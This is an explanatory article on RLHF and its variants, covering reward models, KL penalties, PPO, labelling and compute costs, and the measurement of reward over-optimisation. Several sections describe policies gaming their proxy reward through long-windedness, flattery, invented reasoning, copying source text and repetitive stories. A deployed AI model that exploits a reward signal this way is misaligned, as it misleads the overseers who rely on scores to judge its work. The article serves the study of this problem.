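# Variants of RLHF: what each one changes and what it costs

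## The basic RLHF recipe and where its costs fall

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system, now usually a language model, towards goals that people can recognise but find hard to define in code, such as being helpful or writing a good summary. People compare two of the model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score any output, and the first model then trains to produce outputs with high scores.

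RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, while RLHF and its relatives adjust style and subtler preferences. A newer kind of training uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check, such as whether the final answer is correct, instead of from a learned score. Lambert says RLHF needs far more compute, data and time than instruction tuning, and is prone to problems because its learned score is only a proxy for what people want. Most variants try to reduce either the resources needed or these problems, and quite often they reduce one by increasing the other.

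### How the recipe came together

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per choice. A neural network fitted to those choices supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn more. The feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The paper already included several techniques that were later treated as variants. Christiano and colleagues averaged an ensemble of reward predictors and gathered comparisons throughout training. They also picked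 the clips to label by how much the ensemble disagreed about them, though this made the results worse in some tasks.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to text. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, asked labellers to choose the best of four continuations, and penalised the tuned model for drifting from the original. 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a style, and people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86% to 88% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had learned the labellers' shortcut as well as their preferences.

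In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem mostly by collecting better data. They gathered 64,832 comparisons in large batches and stayed in close contact with the labellers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries.

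Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the recipe to whatever customers typed into an OpenAI test interface. The result was InstructGPT, and labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT's version of the recipe is the one that most variants modify:

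1. Supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model trains on example answers written by labellers, for about 13,000 prompts, and learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. Collecting comparisons. Labellers rank between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts.
3. Training the reward model. A second network learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single number that agrees with the rankings.
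4. Optimising the policy. The fine-tuned model writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This step uses no human labels.

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of the step 1 model, called the reference policy. Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from the supervised models.

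### From choices to scores

A ranking says which response is better and nothing about how much better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, supplies the missing scale. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a person choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / (exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = r(x,A) − r(x,B)

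Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.5 and B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that people will choose A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win. On the usual Elo scale, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

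Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is −log P(the chosen response). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues limited this loss by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95% however large the gap.

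The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted labellers' choices almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another, which was about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. These figures apply to responses like those in the comparison data, but a policy under optimisation soon starts to write different ones.

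### The objective and the KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score could start producing text for which that score is unreliable. The score then keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls, a failure called over-optimisation. The standard recipe therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the reference policy.

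The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: let the policy write a response, ask how many times more probable that response is under the policy than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. In symbols, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π

E stands for the average, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference gives each a probability of 50% while the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters and the divergence is not strictly a distance. For real text, the logarithms add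 up over the tokens. An average shift of 0.1 nats per token, hardly noticeable in any single word, comes to 10 nats over a 100-token response.

The whole objective is then to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has an exact optimum on paper, although training only approaches it. In practice the program takes each sampled response and subtracts β times its log-ratio from its score. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. At that setting, a response that has become 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference loses 0.14 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.14 shifts a prediction from 50% to about 53%. So the penalty is light for any one response, and a modest gain in score can outweigh it.

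Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### PPO in outline

The reward model can say that a response was good but not which of its tokens made it so, and scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. An easy prompt may earn a high score whatever the policy writes. PPO deals with this through a second trained network, the critic, which predicts the reward to expect at each point in a response. One round of training goes like this:

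- The current policy writes a batch of responses.
- The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
- The program compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. The difference is the advantage. If the critic expected 1.5 and the response earned 2.0, the advantage is roughly +0.5, and the tokens in it should become more likely; a response that earned 1.2 has an advantage of about −0.3.
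- The policy takes a limited step in that direction, and the critic trains to predict better next time.

PPO became popular because it limits the step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) takes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the start of the batch, and clips it to a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a good token starts at a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 in that round does not improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the version with clipping averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, but it was negative only because of one task, a simulated running cheetah. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents PPO as a clipped step and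 a learned value function (another name for the critic).

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the frozen reference model throughout training, while the clip limits only how far it moves from where it was at the start of the current batch. Many small steps permitted by the clip can therefore add up to a large change. Readers often confuse the two because both hold the policy back. Evidence from robots may not carry over to language models, which are already well trained when reinforcement learning begins. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average in its RLHF runs.

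PPO can need four networks in memory at once, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out. Step 4 updates the policy and the critic, while the reference policy and the reward model stay frozen and are used only for their outputs. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, critic and reward model the same size, and started the critic from the reward model's parameters. For the largest version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model and a critic of only 6 billion each. This saved a great deal of compute, and they had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

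### Labels, stability and compute

Any change to the recipe draws on three budgets, and a saving in one can turn up as a cost in another.

Labels are the human judgments, and they are hard to count because the unit varies. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before ties were dropped. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in one batch. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are therefore worth much less than 36 separate judgments, and comparing label counts across papers can easily mislead by a factor of ten. Labeller hours are a more consistent measure, when papers report them. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands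 of labeller hours, plus considerable researcher time to keep the quality up. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, which hides disagreement that a second opinion would have revealed.

More labels help, but each additional label helps less. In the summarisation work, each doubling of the comparison data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

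Stability covers sensitivity to settings, collapse during training, and variation between seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). It has no natural unit, which may be why people tend to leave it out when they compare methods. The early papers show its effects. Ziegler and colleagues ran the same β with different seeds and sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own parameters because, when it shared them with the policy, its early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Ahmadian and colleagues say that tuning PPO well takes niche expertise. Instability also increases the compute needed, because of failed runs and the search for settings that work.

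Compute has three parts. Training updates the weights of the policy and the critic. Generation produces the responses one token at a time, a step supervised fine-tuning doesn't need because its texts already exist. Memory has to hold all four networks. For scale, Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is small by later standards.

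Ouyang and colleagues published the compute figures that people still quote, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

| Stage (175-billion-parameter model) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

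Reinforcement learning thus used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but still very little compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building a larger model. The reinforcement learning figure is for a version that mixed eight ordinary pretraining examples into the updates for every reinforcement learning response, because plain PPO had made the model worse on several standard language benchmarks. PPO alone would presumably have used less compute. The figures also leave out the labellers' pay. They cover one family of models in 2022 and don't show what a laboratory spends on post-training today.

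### Where the variants intervene

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. Most variants fit under one of these headings, but iterated RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) do not fit neatly. Iterated RLHF repeats all three stages. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly every week with fresh human feedback. DPO removes a stage by training the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO needs a separate reward model and new responses from the current policy (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024). DPO therefore takes less compute to run and is easier to build, though it may produce a lower-quality policy.

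| Family of variants | Part of the recipe it alters | What changes | Budgets most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalties | Policy optimisation | The strength of the penalty, or the way training estimates it | Stability |
| Reward-model ensembles and cheaper substitutes | Reward modelling | Several scores feed into one, or a single model scores more cautiously | Compute |
| Iterated RLHF | All three, in repeated rounds | New comparisons come from the current policy | Labels, compute |
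| Selective or machine labelling | Feedback collection | Which pairs get a label, and whether a person or a model supplies it | Labels |
| Simpler optimisers | Policy optimisation; with DPO, reward modelling too | Training drops the critic, or the whole reinforcement-learning step | Compute, stability |

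## How over-optimisation is measured

Most variants of RLHF are designed to prevent or delay over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops being useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures, and describes long-windedness, flattery and invented reasoning as ways of exploiting it.

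The direct way to measure over-optimisation is to have people judge the policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. Each policy needs its own batch of human comparisons, and the batches must be large because the differences between policies are often small.

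### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by letting a large reward model stand in for the labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment has four steps:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the large model scores both. The program marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% of them for testing.
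2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, train on the comparisons.
3. An optimiser pushes the policy towards responses that one of the smaller models scores highly. It never uses the large model's scores.
4. The large model scores the resulting responses at each level of optimisation.

The small model's score is the proxy reward and the large model's is the gold reward. Over-optimisation begins where the gold reward peaks. Since the gold model can easily score any number of responses, researchers can plot a whole curve instead of a few points, and repeat the experiment for every change they want to test.

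The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues turned off the KL penalty for nearly all of the reinforcement learning because runs with the penalty showed a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Gao and colleagues compared two optimisers, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This method does not train the policy, but it needs n times as much generation for every answer.

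One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest as n grew.

| n | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
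| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as n grows, because each larger sample includes the smaller one. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. Results for a single prompt are this noisy, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

Choosing the best of n responses amounts to sampling from a new policy, and the usual formula for its divergence from the original is

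KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original policy's responses that score below it. The ranks of the original policy's responses are spread evenly over that range, while the rank of the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n−1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n over the selected responses, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 10. Each additional nat therefore requires nearly three times as many samples.

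*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound, although much of the earlier literature had used it as an exact value. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, so it is reasonable for paragraphs of text but misleading for one-word answers.

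### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that one formula fitted each optimiser:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the results and vary with the optimiser and reward model. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written β.

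The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the peak's position. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

With invented best-of-n coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), where it equals 1.

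| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n gets 90% of the possible gain with 16 samples per prompt and all of it with 147, but loses a third of it by 60,000. If a better reward model halved β, the maximum gain would double and the peak would move to 16 nats. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so over-optimisation would hardly matter for best-of-n in practice.

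Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a fairly demanding test. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. A version without that flaw made worse predictions at large distances. Neither formula came from theory, and no simple curve fit the proxy rewards well.

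Gao and colleagues also suggest different causes for the two coefficients. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any proxy gain is noise on average, so responses that score 2 on the proxy average 1 on the gold model. This noise slows the rise in gold reward, which would show up in α, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. That happens only if the proxy is systematically wrong on unfamiliar responses, as in the example of length. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to this systematic error.

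### What moves the peak

Reward model size had the cleanest effect. With the policy and the data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant and β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimisation and led to a higher gold reward.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results. Training for longer on the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. A reward model that guesses at random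 has a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that a stronger policy does not exploit a reward model more.

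KL divergence is a fair scale for comparing runs of one optimiser, but a claim that one optimiser beats another "at equal KL" carries much less weight. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to over-optimise. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence has nothing to do with reward. A policy can change its wording in ways that add to KL divergence without affecting either reward model's score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked slightly higher.

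### How labels limit the gain

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They show that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the policy may have from the reference. Their exact upper bound is

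gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The value of p represents how much labels on one prompt help with another.

The bound is based on picking the best of several random candidates. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ·√(2 log m) above the average, so the gain depends on how many candidates the policy can effectively choose from. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget allows a choice among roughly exp(K) candidates. The smaller of these two numbers, 2pM or exp(K), limits the effective number of candidates and therefore the gain.

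The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution and that the policy before optimisation contains no information about them. It also assumes that the labeller's pairs are fixed in advance, without knowledge of the rewards or future prompts, so the bound does not cover schemes that choose what to label as they go. The bound holds for both noisy and clean labels. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so a better proof could tighten it by at most that factor.

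The benefit of ten times more labels depends on the starting point. The figures below are calculated from the bound for an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, assuming the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

| Relevant share p | Limit at 10,000 | Limit at 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45σ | 4.94σ | 11% |
| 0.001 | 2.47σ | 3.26σ | 32% |

Using the extra labels also requires up to log 10, or 2.3 nats, of additional KL budget. With a budget of 4 nats and p = 1, the limit stays at 2.83σ despite the 90,000 new comparisons. Nobody knows the right value of p for real data, so the table is useful mainly for showing that extra labels bring diminishing returns, and none when the KL budget is the tighter limit. The bound describes the best that any policy could do with the data, so it levels off instead of turning down as Gao and colleagues' curves do. A real policy optimising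 a flawed proxy can still get worse after its peak. Aouad and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The measured quantity was the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples, at each of ten dataset sizes from 600 upwards. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

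The evidence is strong for steeply diminishing returns but weaker for the exact shape of the curve. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, plain log M fitted about as well as √log M. The fit was also looser with noisy labels, at about 95% to 96%. Each curve's starting point and slope were fitted freely, so the test checks the shape but not the constants in the bound. The researchers added labels by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results are little evidence about labelling the same prompts more densely. They trained no policy by reinforcement learning and used no human labels. In the four prompts whose gold scores they examined closely, the scores were skewed rather than normal, as the formula assumes, but the formula seems to hold despite this.

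### Where the gold-model method falls short

Simulated labellers are more consistent than people, which can hide over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on about 10,000 comparisons from each of three sources: paid crowdworkers, GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated labellers with 25% of their choices flipped at random. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, further optimisation eventually made the policies worse. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they saw no over-optimisation, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. Human judges instead preferred PPO, which won 55% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 51% for best-of-1,024.

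The single prompt matched the majority view of three people about as often as another person did, so poor judgment does not explain its failure. But GPT-4 was more consistent than people, departing from its own majority only 10% of the time, while individual people departed from the human majority 35% of the time. Dubois and colleagues suspect that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, which brings on over-optimisation sooner.

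Gao and colleagues' labels had even less noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Over-optimisation still appeared, so label noise cannot be its only cause. With human labels, the threshold would probably be higher than their 2,000 comparisons, and gold rewards would probably peak at shorter distances.

A second weakness is that the gold model may share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to people. If both models overrate confident nonsense, the gold reward keeps rising and the experiment records an improvement. In the riddle, for example, the gold model wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge. Experiments of this kind also cannot detect a mismatch between what labellers choose and what they actually want.

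Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) checked the gold model they used in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They had trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which did not. The gold model, judges and policies all came from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model also answered without reasoning. According to the gold model, policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. In the two settings they rechecked, the leads were 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual scale would mean winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. When a different, larger Qwen3 judge made the comparisons, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. The samples are small and the second judge is also a language model,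 but the advantage may partly reflect a bias that the gold model shares with the non-reasoning judges.

The stories had another fault, repetition across prompts, which the gold model could not detect because it compares two stories for the same prompt. In one setting, 94% of the quick-judge policy's outputs at its peak began with the same line.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor substitute for running the whole experiment, though it takes less work. In Raychev and colleagues' work, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but training against them usually produced policies that the gold model rated worse. One judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

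Simulated labels rank methods better than these problems might suggest. Across eleven systems, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results, though that includes five systems they had not trained. Checking a few policies with people is also affordable. It cost them $242 per model for 805 instructions, so a study can trace its curves with a gold model and still have people evaluate the policies at the peak and well past it.

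## The KL penalty: what it does and fails to do

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation. It limits how far probability can shift towards high-scoring responses, whether or not the scores are accurate, so it restricts real improvement as well as exploitation of the reward model's errors. Researchers have modified the penalty in several ways, and some now leave it out.

### The best policy under the penalty

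For a single prompt, training tries to maximise E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The policy that does this is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its score.

To prove this, write the KL divergence as an average and take out a factor of −β:

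E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The product inside the last logarithm equals Z·π*(y), so the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and describes the result as long known in control theory.

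If response A scores Δ points more than response B, the optimal policy π* multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp(Δ/β). A response that the reference policy never produces still has zero probability under π*, however high its score. No other policy at the same KL divergence from the reference has a higher average proxy reward, because it would then achieve a higher objective value than π*.

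Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the matching formula for individual tokens. At each point s in a response, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of the next token a by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Q is the expected reward after choosing that token, minus expected future penalties, and V makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two versions agree because the KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Brown and colleagues call PPO's handling of the penalty ad hoc and built an algorithm whose policy always has this form. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, it did about as well as PPO on the penalised objective, so PPO's handling seems to have done little harm there, but a language-model judge preferred the new algorithm's responses.

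The optimum's distance from the reference policy depends on β and on how much the scores vary. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum raises the average proxy reward by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the gain is 50 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 1,250 nats. The normal assumption cannot hold that far out, but with such a small β, the optimum is probably still so distant that the length of training limits the policy's drift more than the penalty does.

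### The optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, which gives each response a probability before the reward is considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which combines the two. On this reading, RLHF with a KL penalty approximates the posterior distribution over responses rather than looking for the single best response.

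Under this interpretation, β also sets how much the reward counts as evidence. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β), which amounts to counting the same evidence twice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while at the other extreme the reward is taken as absolute truth.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so a model asked for a story would always write the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward alone made the outputs less fluent or less varied.

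One objection is that variety has little value in tasks like translation, where a user wants one good answer. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

The Bayesian view separates the choice of target, the posterior, from the method used to reach it. If the reward model overrates a response, a better optimiser only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. A program can also approximate the posterior without training, by sampling from the reference policy and discarding unsuitable responses. But the Bayesian update does not account for uncertainty in the reward model's scores.

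Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β and does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training. The case where rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy gives a partial explanation, because the gain at the optimum is then σ·√(2·KL). However, this formula describes the optima for different values of β, not the stages of one training run.

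### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is harmless but useless, B is good, and C is a rare, bad response that the reward model greatly overrates.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −1 |

The closed-form optimum gives these results as β falls:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
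|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.28 |

With β = 1, for example, the weights before normalising are 0.70 × 1, 0.29 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 20.1. They add up to 1.69, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

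As β falls, the policy at first gains more from B than it loses from C. True value peaks at about 0.37, near β = 1.35. At β = 0.5, C has overtaken B and the policy is much worse than the initial policy, even though its proxy reward has more than doubled since β = 1. The example reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, with only one scoring error, on a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time.

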